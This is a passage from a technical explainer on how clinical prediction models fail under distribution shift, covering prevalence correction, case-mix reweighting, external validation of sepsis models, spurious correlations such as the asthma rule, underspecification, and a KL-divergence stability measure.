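Bayes' rule also explains much of the disagreement over thresholds. Lu and colleagues used an alarm threshold of 0.64 for one set of Thai blood counts and 0.21 for the Philippine data. Adjusting a prediction of 0.64 from the Thai prevalence to the Philippine one gives 0.18, which is close to 0.21, so the two thresholds require nearly the same strength of evidence.

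A hospital that doesn't know its prevalence could try to estimate it from the alarm rate. In the example, 11.4% of patients trigger the alarm after the label shift. Since 0.114 = 0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′), the prevalence π′ must be 2%. But a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false positive rate at the new hospital is 12% instead of 10%, the alarm rate is 13.4%, and the same calculation puts the prevalence at 4.8%. If the false positive rate is 8%, the estimate is below zero.

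Lu and colleagues tried a method of this sort, and it did worst of the three they compared, with several estimates outside the possible range. A second method, which selects the prevalence that best agrees with the average corrected prediction, typically gave estimates about 20% too high. Averaging the uncorrected predictions had a median error of under 2%, probably because its errors went in both directions, but none of the methods was consistently reliable. Measuring the prevalence directly seems safer. Testing 200 randomly chosen patients would estimate a prevalence of 10% to within about four percentage points.

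### When the mix of patients changes

The predictions in the two-group example stayed correct under covariate shift because the model had the right risk for each group. Most models have the wrong risk for some patients, and how much this matters depends on the mix of patients.

Suppose the true risk of a disease is 2% at age 40, 4% at 60 and 18% at 80, and a developer fits a straight line to data from a hospital whose patients are all 40 or 60. The line passes exactly through both points, so a held-out test at the same hospital will not reveal a problem. But the line predicts a risk of only 6% at age 80. In another hospital with equal numbers of patients at each of the three ages, the average prediction is 4% and the actual rate is 8%, even though the risk at each age is the same as before.

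Refitting the line to the new mix by least squares gives 0%, 8% and 16%, which is much better at 80 but twice the true risk at 60. No straight line fits every age, and the best-fitting line depends on which patients are in the data. A model like this one, where no setting of the coefficients gives the true risks, is misspecified. A curve of the right shape would fit every age whatever the mix, provided the training data included enough old patients to estimate it.

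Age caused this problem in the dengue study. The Vietnamese and Thai data covered only children under 16, and models fitted to them did much worse on the Indonesian and Philippine data, which include adults. The lowest AUROC was 0.55. Models fitted to data from all ages and tested on children always had an AUROC above 0.75. When Lu and colleagues removed the adults from the test data, the AUROC of the models fitted to children rose above 0.75 too. Support vector machines, which don't impose a fixed shape on the relation with age, were less sensitive to the difference in ages than logistic regression. Adding features did not prevent the problem. With 11 features, a logistic regression fitted to the Vietnamese children ranked Philippine and Malaysian patients worse than chance.

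If a developer has some data from the new population, reweighting can make the compromise suit it. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, do this in two steps ("case-mix shift" is the usual medical name for covariate shift). They first fit a model that predicts, from the features alone, whether a patient belongs to the old or the new data. Each old patient then gets the weight

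w(x) = P(new | x) / P(old | x) × (number of old patients / number of new patients),

up to a maximum of 1, and the risk model is fitted to everyone with these weights. The formula estimates how common patients with features x are in the new data relative to the old. If people in their forties make up 20% of the old patients and 5% of the new ones, each old patient of that age counts for a quarter. The cap prevents a few highly relevant old patients from counting several times over, which would make the data look more plentiful than they are.

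Elayan and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and some overlap between the populations, a correct model would recover the true risks whatever the mix of patients, so adjusting for the mix should in theory be unnecessary. With limited data every model has errors, and it is better for them to fall on types of patients who will be rare where the model is used.

They tested the reweighting method on 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge, and created the shift artificially by splitting the patients by age. Their main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With partly overlapping ages and 20,000 new patients (about 40 cardiac arrests, at the overall rate), the reweighted model had a slope of 0.98 and beat the alternatives.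 When there were enough new patients to fit a model on them alone, ignoring the old patients gave a slope of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for reweighting. When the ages did not overlap, the old patients received weights near zero, so reweighting was nearly the same as ignoring them. Both approaches then had a slope of 0.77 with 20,000 new patients.

Elayan and colleagues recommend using the method routinely because they say it carries no penalty. That recommendation seems too strong, given the 0.92 against 0.95. In the same group's later simulation, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026), reweighting clearly did worse than simpler methods when the average of one feature differed by four standard deviations between the two populations. It again discarded all the old data, which the simpler methods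 kept. In a pure covariate shift, the old patients' data still carry correct information about risk, so it is wasteful to discard them.

### When the risks themselves change

Concept shift is harder to correct because knowing the new patient mix or prevalence is not generally enough. The 2026 simulation separates two versions. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of the outcome are β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …. In the first version, only the intercept β₀ changes, so everyone's odds go up or down by the same factor. In the second, one of the other coefficients changes, so its feature becomes more or less important.

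A changed intercept is easy to correct by re-estimating it from local outcomes, so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. The model's ranking of patients stays the same. Elayan and colleagues cite APACHE III-j, an American model for deaths in intensive care, which overestimated the risk of death for Japanese patients more than twofold. Its predictions improved after recalibration on Japanese data. A better or worse standard of care could change the intercept alone if it changed all patients' odds by about the same factor.

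In one simulation, a feature's coefficient was 0.5 in the target population and 0.9 in a related one. Re-estimating only the intercept on target patients corrected the average predictions of a model built on the related population, but the median calibration slope over 200 runs was 0.75, so high predicted risks were too high and low ones too low. When only the intercept differed between the populations, re-estimating it worked about as well as when the populations did not differ.

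Re-estimating the slope as well, which means multiplying every patient's log-odds by one common number, corrected the spread of the predictions on average but made results vary more from run to run. With all three kinds of change at once, the median slope was 0.995, but the middle 95% of runs ranged from 0.74 to 1.29. A common multiplier also can't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't undo any loss of AUROC. To repair the ranking, a developer must re-estimate the coefficient that changed, which takes more outcomes from the new population and some idea of which coefficient it is.

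The simulation compares repairs only with one another, not with an unrepaired model, so it doesn't measure how much damage each shift would do if nobody noticed it. It also changes coefficients without specifying a cause. In hospitals, the usual causes are new treatments, new tests and changes in how clinicians order them. Features whose meaning depends on these ordering habits are especially vulnerable, a problem closely tied to unexamined correlations.

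### Testing a finished model somewhere else

All of these repairs require someone to know what has changed, and the first evidence usually comes from an external validation. The evaluators freeze the model, including its threshold, and map its inputs to the new hospital's records. They score all eligible patients over some period, or as many as possible, and compare the scores with outcomes defined as they were in training. They should report the AUROC, the calibration and the results at the threshold staff would use, since the worked example shows that any one of these can look acceptable when another is very poor. If they refit the model to local data first, they are testing whether the method used to build it works at the new hospital, which is useful to know but provides little evidence about the original formula.

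AUROC may fall because the new patients are harder to tell apart or because the formula is wrong for them. One way to check is to train a second model on local data and test both models on the same local patients.

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) used 216,536 stays from three collections of intensive care records: MIMIC-IV from one American centre, eICU from many American hospitals, and HiRID from one Swiss centre. They applied the same sepsis definition to all three collections and trained three types of neural network to predict sepsis.

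Tranchellini and colleagues first compared the inputs. Of 48 features that change during a stay, such as blood pressure and laboratory values, between 18 and 29 (37% to 60%) differed between any two collections with high statistical significance in their means, variances, minimums and maximums. With this many patients, though, even trivial differences are statistically significant. The two American collections differed significantly on the largest number of features, 29, but only seven features had a medium or large difference relative to their spread, compared with 16 and 18 in the comparisons with the Swiss data. Some differences may be clerical. For example, values for one type of white blood cell ran from 0 to 100% in one collection and from 0 to 10% in the others, which the researchers think could reflect different laboratory reporting.

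A convolutional network trained on the Swiss data had an AUROC of 0.748 on other Swiss patients and 0.610 on eICU patients. But a network of the same type trained on eICU reached only 0.702. So about a third of the drop (0.046) seems to come from eICU patients being harder to predict, and the rest (0.092) from using a model trained elsewhere. Across all pairings and network types, a model trained elsewhere scored 0.06 to 0.13 below one trained on the full local data.

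| Trained on | Used on | Imported model | Trained on 5% of local data | Trained on all local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| eICU | HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| HiRID | MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| HiRID | eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.702 |

*AUROC of the convolutional networks that Tranchellini and colleagues trained.*

A model imported from another hospital can still be the best one available. On HiRID and MIMIC-IV, a new network trained on 5% of the local data did far worse than the imported one. With up to about 8,000 local stays, retraining the imported network worked best. Between 8,000 and 32,000, the most reliable methods trained on both hospitals' data and pushed the network to represent the two similarly. With more than that, pooling the data or training only on local patients did at least as well overall. Fine-tuning, the standard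 approach in earlier research, consistently did worse than the best alternatives.

Tranchellini and colleagues describe these differences as covariate shift, but they didn't check whether patients with the same features had the same risk at each site, and they acknowledge that the sepsis labels may have differed subtly. They also don't report calibration or results at a fixed threshold. Their results show that an imported model ranks patients less accurately than a local one, but not which kind of shift is responsible.

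Calibration can deteriorate more than ranking. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarises a test in which a pregnancy risk model built on Asian benchmark data was applied to 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which many developers would accept. The expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies, rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.73. The sample was too small to show whether the model has any value for those women. Performance also depended on the training data, as models trained on one public source kept an AUROC of 0.92 in Nigeria, while those trained on another fell to 0.82.

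An external validation measures the loss R(f, Q) on one new distribution Q, whereas W(δ) is the worst loss over many distributions. Several validations give a better idea of the range of losses, as the history of the Epic sepsis model shows.

### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression with the same fixed coefficients in every hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. An external validation published in 2021 found an AUROC of 0.63, which Tranchellini and colleagues note was far below the company's own figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in other validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

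Wong and colleagues suggest several causes, including the problem with the outcome labels and the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was in part predicting sepsis from the doctors' own diagnosis. How well that works depends on how early and how freely a hospital prescribes antibiotics, and an alarm that follows the prescription comes too late to be much use.

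Wong and colleagues also ran this version on the same patients as its locally tuned successor. The new version did better at every site and threshold. AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. At a sensitivity of 60%, between 7% and 14% of patients with an alarm had sepsis under the old version, compared with 13% to 26% under the new one.

Epic changed the type of model at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from local fitting. The comparison also doesn't show that the second version would perform better at a new hospital that installed it without tuning, since none of the four did that. Its performance seems fairly steady, at least in the short run. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC of their local copy every week for almost six months and found no drift.

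The new version may still depend on what doctors do. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first such order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made no difference. Wong and colleagues cut them off at the earliest order for a lactate test, a culture or antibiotics, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The results are hard to reconcile without knowing more about when each hospital orders lactate tests, but a hospital that changes its rules for ordering them would have good reason to revalidate the model.

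Even with local tuning, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alarms, depending on the site, to find one that is followed by sepsis within four hours. In August 2025, three years after the replacement came out, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still running the first version, more than were using the new one.

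## How unexamined correlations break a model

A shortcut feature predicts the outcome in the training data through a relation that may not hold elsewhere. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic orders as a predictor. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged to be cancerous. A model built on health-survey data relied on home visits.

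Machine learning researchers usually call such correlations "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) documents that they often mean only that the correlation fails outside the training data. A correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be strong and have a good explanation.

### Two correlated features

Suppose a developer has two features, X₁ and X₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The outcome is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both features. X₂ has no effect on Y.

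One model uses X₁ as its prediction of Y. Its average squared error is 1.00, all of it from the noise. Another model uses X₂ instead. Its error is

E[(X₁ + noise − X₂)²] = 1 + 2(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the features. With ρ = 0.95 this is 1.10, so the second model looks nearly as good as the first. If the correlation falls to 0.5, the second model's error rises to 2.00, while the first model's stays at 1.00. An error of 2.00 is what the developer would get by predicting the average for everyone. (Least squares would give X₂ a weight of 0.95 instead of 1, and the errors would be 1.10 and 1.95.)

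Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so a feature-by-feature comparison like the one Tranchellini and colleagues made between hospitals would miss the change. Checking every pairwise correlation would reveal it, but their 48 features make 1,128 pairs, and a relation among three features can change while all the pairwise correlations stay the same.

If the developer has both features, the change is a covariate shift, because the distribution of Y given X₁ and X₂ hasn't changed. If the developer has only X₂, it is a concept shift, because the average of Y for a given X₂ has changed from 0.95X₂ to 0.5X₂.

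A developer who has both features is safe only if the records contain X₁ exactly. In that case, with enough data, least squares gives X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of 0. If the records instead contain X₁ with a random error of variance 0.1, the best linear model gives the recorded X₁ a weight of 0.49 and X₂ a weight of 0.48, because X₂ helps to correct the recording errors. More data from the same hospital would not change these weights.

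| Features used | Error when ρ = 0.95 | Error when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, recorded exactly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₂ | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| X₁, recorded with error | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| X₁, recorded with error, and X₂ | 1.05 | 1.27 |

Models can also rely on shortcuts they don't need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed, but the classifiers still relied on spurious features. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that the spurious correlation produces in the training data.

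### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a large multi-institution project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

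The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach care faster.

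A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had made their risk low. A held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same treatment. Correcting the rule would probably have made the test score slightly worse.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they had found the problem only because another method happened to produce it as a rule, and they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had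 learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more transparent model to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. The model adds up one curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each part separately. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that all three effects have the same cause. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, also had a lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

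In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's intended use. He gave no count to support this, and it almost certainly isn't literally true of every model. Still, the pneumonia data alone contained several possible examples, and the researchers in the 1990s had noticed only one.

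Finding such a pattern is easier than deciding what to replace it with. Removing the asthma term makes the model score asthmatic patients like everyone else, although their risk is higher without prompt treatment. The data give little help in choosing a better value because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma feature before training may not remove the pattern, since a refitted model could learn part of it from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the records. Caruana recommends keeping such features in the data and editing the finished model.

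The asthma pattern is an error only for some uses. As Caruana points out, an insurer that wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die under current treatment should use it. The pattern relies on the assumption that patients will keep getting the same treatment, which fails when the model is used to decide their treatment. The assumption holds for the insurer because its use of the model does not affect treatment.

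### Stable and unstable associations

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, use the asthma case to introduce a general method for finding such problems. They draw a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. They mark an arrow as unstable if the relationship it represents could differ between the places where a model might be used. In the pneumonia graph, the arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because it represents a hospital's admission policy.

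The policy affects the association between asthma and death through the formula

P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P(care | asthma),

where the sum runs over the two possibilities, intensive care or not. Suppose that 4% of asthmatic patients die if they get intensive care and 20% die if they do not. (These figures are invented.) A hospital that sends 90% of them to intensive care will record a death rate of 5.6%. If it sends only 30%, the rate will be 15.2%, and if it sends none, 20%. A model without information about care would learn the 5.6% and be badly wrong under the other policies. A model that knew who received intensive care could learn the 4% and the 20%, and these would hold under every policy. For triage, the useful prediction is the 20%.

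This solution assumes that the records contain everything else doctors used to choose patients for intensive care. If doctors chose the asthmatic patients who looked worst, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, a new policy would change which patients ended up in each group, and so change the 4% and the 20%.

In general, an association between two variables runs along a path of arrows in the graph. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that a prediction is stable if no open path with an unstable arrow connects the model's features to the outcome and the process that produces the outcome is stable. Adding a feature can close a path. For example, adding whether a patient received intensive care closes the path from asthma through intensive care to death.

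Adding a feature can also open a path. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and each hospital department's equipment produces its own style of image, such as the orientation or the text in the corner. If some departments see more pneumonia than others, an image's style helps predict the department and therefore the diagnosis. Style becomes misleading when a department buys a new machine. If the records do not include the department, using either the image or its style opens the unstable path. The only stable prediction from the recorded features is then the overall pneumonia rate, which is the same for every patient.

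More complex calculations can keep more of the useful information. One estimates what the diagnosis would be if someone had set the image style from outside, which removes every arrow into style from the calculation. A more precise method can remove a single arrow. It uses counterfactuals, which are the values a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different. Both methods need stronger assumptions than an ordinary prediction, which developers can always estimate from the training data. Sometimes no amount of training data is enough to determine the result of either method, and counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations that link the variables.

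### What stability costs

Removing an unstable association usually makes a model less accurate where it was trained. In the example with recording errors, the model that used only X₁ had an error of 1.09, and adding X₂ reduced it to 1.05. The model with both features remains more accurate until the correlation between them falls below about 0.86. If it never falls that far, leaving out X₂ only makes predictions worse.

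The stable model's worst rise in loss, W(δ), is zero for this particular shift, however large the shift is, but its loss is higher to begin with. Subbaswamy and colleagues examined this trade-off in a simulation where one association had a strength of 5 in the training environment and varied elsewhere. The model that used the association had a lower average error than the stable model when the standard deviation of the strength was below 3.1, but its worst error was higher at every standard deviation they tried.

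They also tested the trade-off on 17,379 hourly records from a bike rental scheme, predicting the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They trained each model on one season and tested it on the other three. An existing method for finding stable features kept only humidity and wind speed.

| | All four features | Stable features only |
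|---|---|---|
| Median squared error, training season | 37 | 41 |
| Average squared error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of squared errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was worse on average even in the seasons it had not been trained on, although the method had used data from all four seasons to choose its features. It did protect against very large errors. Four seasons are not many environments, and for bike rentals the average probably matters more than the worst season. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that safety-critical uses may call for guarding against the worst case, which seems right for deciding which pneumonia patients to send home.

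### Many models that fit equally well

In the asthma case, any accurate model would have learned the misleading pattern, because that pattern improved predictions in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call underspecification, where a training procedure could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently after a shift, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

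This can happen with the two features even when the records contain X₁ exactly. With only 100 training cases, least squares would typically get the weight of X₂ wrong by about 0.3. A model that gives each feature a weight of one half has an error of 1.025, compared with 1.00 for the right model. In a test on 200 held-out cases, that difference would be about as large as its own standard error, so it would be easy to miss. If the correlation then falls to 0.5, the equal-weight model's error rises to 1.25.

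D'Amour and colleagues found a real example in genetics. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants, and because people often inherit neighbouring variants together, developers usually keep one variant from each highly correlated cluster. They built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All the scores had similar errors on British people from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The errors varied far more on people the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank in the first group poorly predicted its rank in the second (a rank correlation of 0.14).

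An epidemic model gives the most extreme case. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day both give a growth rate of 0.2, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

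The other experiments used neural networks, and most changed only the random seed between copies of a model. Among 50 copies of an image classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary held-out photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in AUROC on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test images. Two of those copies had nearly the same calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. The evidence was weaker for a model of skin conditions, where sampling noise could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

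The experiment closest to the sepsis models concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three types of network and five random seeds for each. Doctors diagnose the injury from a blood test for creatinine. Most patients routinely have this test in the morning, but doctors may order extra tests at other hours for patients they are worried about. A model can therefore use the time of a test as a sign that a doctor is worried, just as Epic's first model used antibiotic orders.

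To test how much the models relied on these correlations, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the patients' records to other times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the differences between models grew. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their alarm decisions mostly for different patients and times. The test is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that time of day carries some real information about the kidneys. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without time stamps did equally well on ordinary held-out data, so relying on time of day seems to have been unnecessary.

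That result suggests when a developer can make a model stable without losing accuracy. If a shortcut adds information that the other features lack, as X₂ does when X₁ has recording errors, removing it makes the model less accurate. If the training procedure merely happened to choose a model that uses the shortcut, the developer can select or train another with little or no loss of accuracy, but still has to know which shortcut to look for. Averaging all the models is unreliable because some of them may do badly after the shift.

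Later work suggests that changing the seed reveals only part of this variation. In Miller and Blume's simulations, using new training cases had a much larger effect than changing the seed. D'Amour and colleagues had already expected that varying more training choices would reveal many more equally good models. A 2025 study of chest X-rays varied the type of network, its earlier training and its settings, and found that models with better held-out scores did worse on many images.

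### Whether better models do better elsewhere

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on unfamiliar data. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because, when researchers test many models and plot one accuracy against the other, the points lie close to a straight line. Many researchers took it to mean that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a shortcut should raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on unfamiliar data.

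Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for exceptions within the unfamiliar data. They trained 1,800 models on four pooled datasets to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from an institution that had contributed no training data. Across all these images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy at the new institution was about 0.86.

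They then searched for a subset of the new images on which this correlation was as low as possible. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose the best version of the subset, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60 or −0.46, depending on the calculation. On a subset of 10,000, it was −0.99. Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these subsets, but the overall correlation was positive because they did so much better on the remaining images.

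A university news article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes the finding more dramatically, reporting that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The paper's result is about images rather than patients, and it shows a tendency across hundreds of models, which is weaker than a complete reversal of their order. A correlation also does not show how much accuracy the better models lost, and the loss could be small even if the pattern is very regular.

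Some simple explanations do not fit this result. Random subsets of the images kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets chosen from the images that most models got wrong had weak correlations when small, moderately negative ones when somewhat larger, and positive ones when large, so difficult images or wrong labels do not fully explain the result. It also held, though less strongly, when the search used some families of networks and the final test used others. The share of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset found by the search (39%) as in the full data (38%), which counts against the possibility that the more accurate models simply called more X-rays normal and so did worse on abnormal images without using any shortcut.

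None of this identifies the shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest area. One category of pleural findings made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full data, too small a difference for a hospital to use in deciding which patients to worry about. The researchers needed the correct diagnoses for the new images and the predictions of many models to find the subset, and a hospital considering a new model has neither.

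The size of the affected subset also varied between tasks, from about half of the data for identifying toxic online comments to 6% for recognising objects in sketches. For detecting tumours in tissue from two hospitals, it was 25% and 40%. Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that the overall positive correlation is often an artefact of combining different kinds of cases. In the published abstract, they write that it "can be" one, which fits these results better.

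Held-out scores are most reliable for predicting average performance on shifted data and for comparing models that differ widely in quality. A hospital choosing between a mediocre model and a much more accurate one should expect the second to do better on its patients overall. When the models have nearly the same held-out score, that score is a poor guide to which will do better after a shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs, the correlation between held-out score and performance under the shift was weak, and the data were consistent with no correlation at all. For particular groups of patients, models with higher held-out scores can even do worse, so a hospital that cares about such a group needs to test the models on it directly.

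Models trained on very broad data may behave differently. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested systems that handle both images and text, without training them on these tasks. The systems' accuracy on familiar data correlated with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. But this does not show that the systems avoid shortcuts, because both sets of images may have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

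### Training for invariance

Invariance methods are meant to remove shortcuts during training. A developer gathers data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. Suppose the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0.95 at one hospital and 0.5 at another. The best weight for X₂ on its own is 0.95 at the first and 0.5 at the second, while the best weight for X₁ is 1 at both. The method would therefore keep X₁ and reject X₂.

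The main objection is that this only works if the training environments differ in the same respects as the future ones. If the correlation had been 0.95 at both hospitals, X₂ would have passed the test. If every hospital in the training data sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, their low death rate is the same everywhere, and an invariance method will treat asthma as protective. Adding more hospitals with the same policy would make the pattern look more trustworthy.

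Another approach is to specify in advance which association may change. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, consider a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays when the disease is more common in one sex in the training data. An X-ray reveals a patient's sex, so the model can use sex as a shortcut. Makar and D'Amour want the model's expected loss to stay the same if only the association between sex and pneumonia changes.

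They show that this happens if the model's predictions have the same distribution for men and women with pneumonia, and also for men and women without it. Write R(v, y) for the average loss among patients of sex v with diagnosis y. The overall loss is

Σ P(y) × [P(male | y) × R(male, y) + P(female | y) × R(female, y)],

where the sum runs over the two diagnoses. If R(male, y) = R(female, y) for each diagnosis, the proportions of men and women make no difference.

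The proof depends on a causal graph. Makar and D'Amour assume that pneumonia and sex both affect the X-ray and neither affects the other. They also assume that the model can recover the signs of pneumonia from the image, and that every combination of sex and diagnosis appears in the training data. They call some of these assumptions fairly strong but plausible for this task. The assumptions are not plausible for other tasks. For example, heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so an analysis that separates the signs of disease from the signs of age would have to change. When the features cause the outcome, as environmental risks cause heart disease, the relation between the two criteria also differs substantially.

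Invariance methods have a mixed record in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues cite several studies in which no method consistently beat ordinary training on the standard benchmarks. Average accuracy may be the wrong way to judge these methods, since it can hide improvements for the patients whom a shortcut harms. Judging by the bike rental data, a stable model may do worse on average and still avoid the worst errors. But a developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can target it directly, as one group did by training a sepsis model to ignore test ordering.

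## The smallest shift that makes a model unacceptable

To use W(δ), the worst rise in loss over all shifts of size δ, somebody has to choose δ. A medical director may know that an error rate above 15% would make an alarm useless, but probably has no opinion on how many units of distribution shift to expect next year. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, therefore start from the loss. The user chooses y, the highest average loss they would tolerate, and the stability measure is the size of the smallest distribution shift that pushes the average loss up to y. A higher value means a more stable model. (In a 2024 revision of the paper, Namkoong and colleagues credit the measure itself to two earlier groups of researchers. Their own mathematical results concern how well anyone can estimate it.)

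### Measuring a shift by reweighting cases

The size of a shift here is its Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the test data come from a distribution P, and Q is another distribution, the divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) × log[Q(z)/P(z)],

where the sum runs over all kinds of case z. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Write R for the loss on a case. The stability measure I(y) is the smallest value of D(Q‖P) among all distributions Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y.

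Searching through every possible distribution sounds hopeless, but the problem reduces to a search for a single number. For any λ ≥ 0, define a "tilted" version of P:

Q_λ(z) = P(z) × e^(λR(z)) / M(λ), where M(λ) = E_P[e^(λR)].

Dividing by M(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for every Q,

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q_λ) + λE_Q[R] − log M(λ).

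The first term on the right is never negative, and E_Q[R] is at least y for every Q that makes the model unacceptable. So no such Q can have a divergence below λy − log M(λ), whatever λ is. If we choose λ so that the tilted distribution has an average loss of exactly y, then Q_λ reaches this bound, because its divergence from itself is zero. Therefore

I(y) = the largest value of λy − log E_P[e^(λR)] over all λ.

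This is the dual form of the measure. An evaluator estimates it by replacing the expectation with an average over the test cases and finding the best λ numerically.

The tilted distribution is also informative, since it is the smallest shift that makes the model unacceptable. It contains the same cases as before but multiplies each one's weight by e^(λR), so cases with higher losses count for more.

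Take a model that is wrong about 10% of patients, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For a limit of 15%, each wrong case needs 1.59 times the weight of a right one. Among 1,000 patients, the 100 wrong cases then count as 150 and the other 900 as 850. The stability is

0.15 × log(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × log(0.85/0.90) = 0.012.

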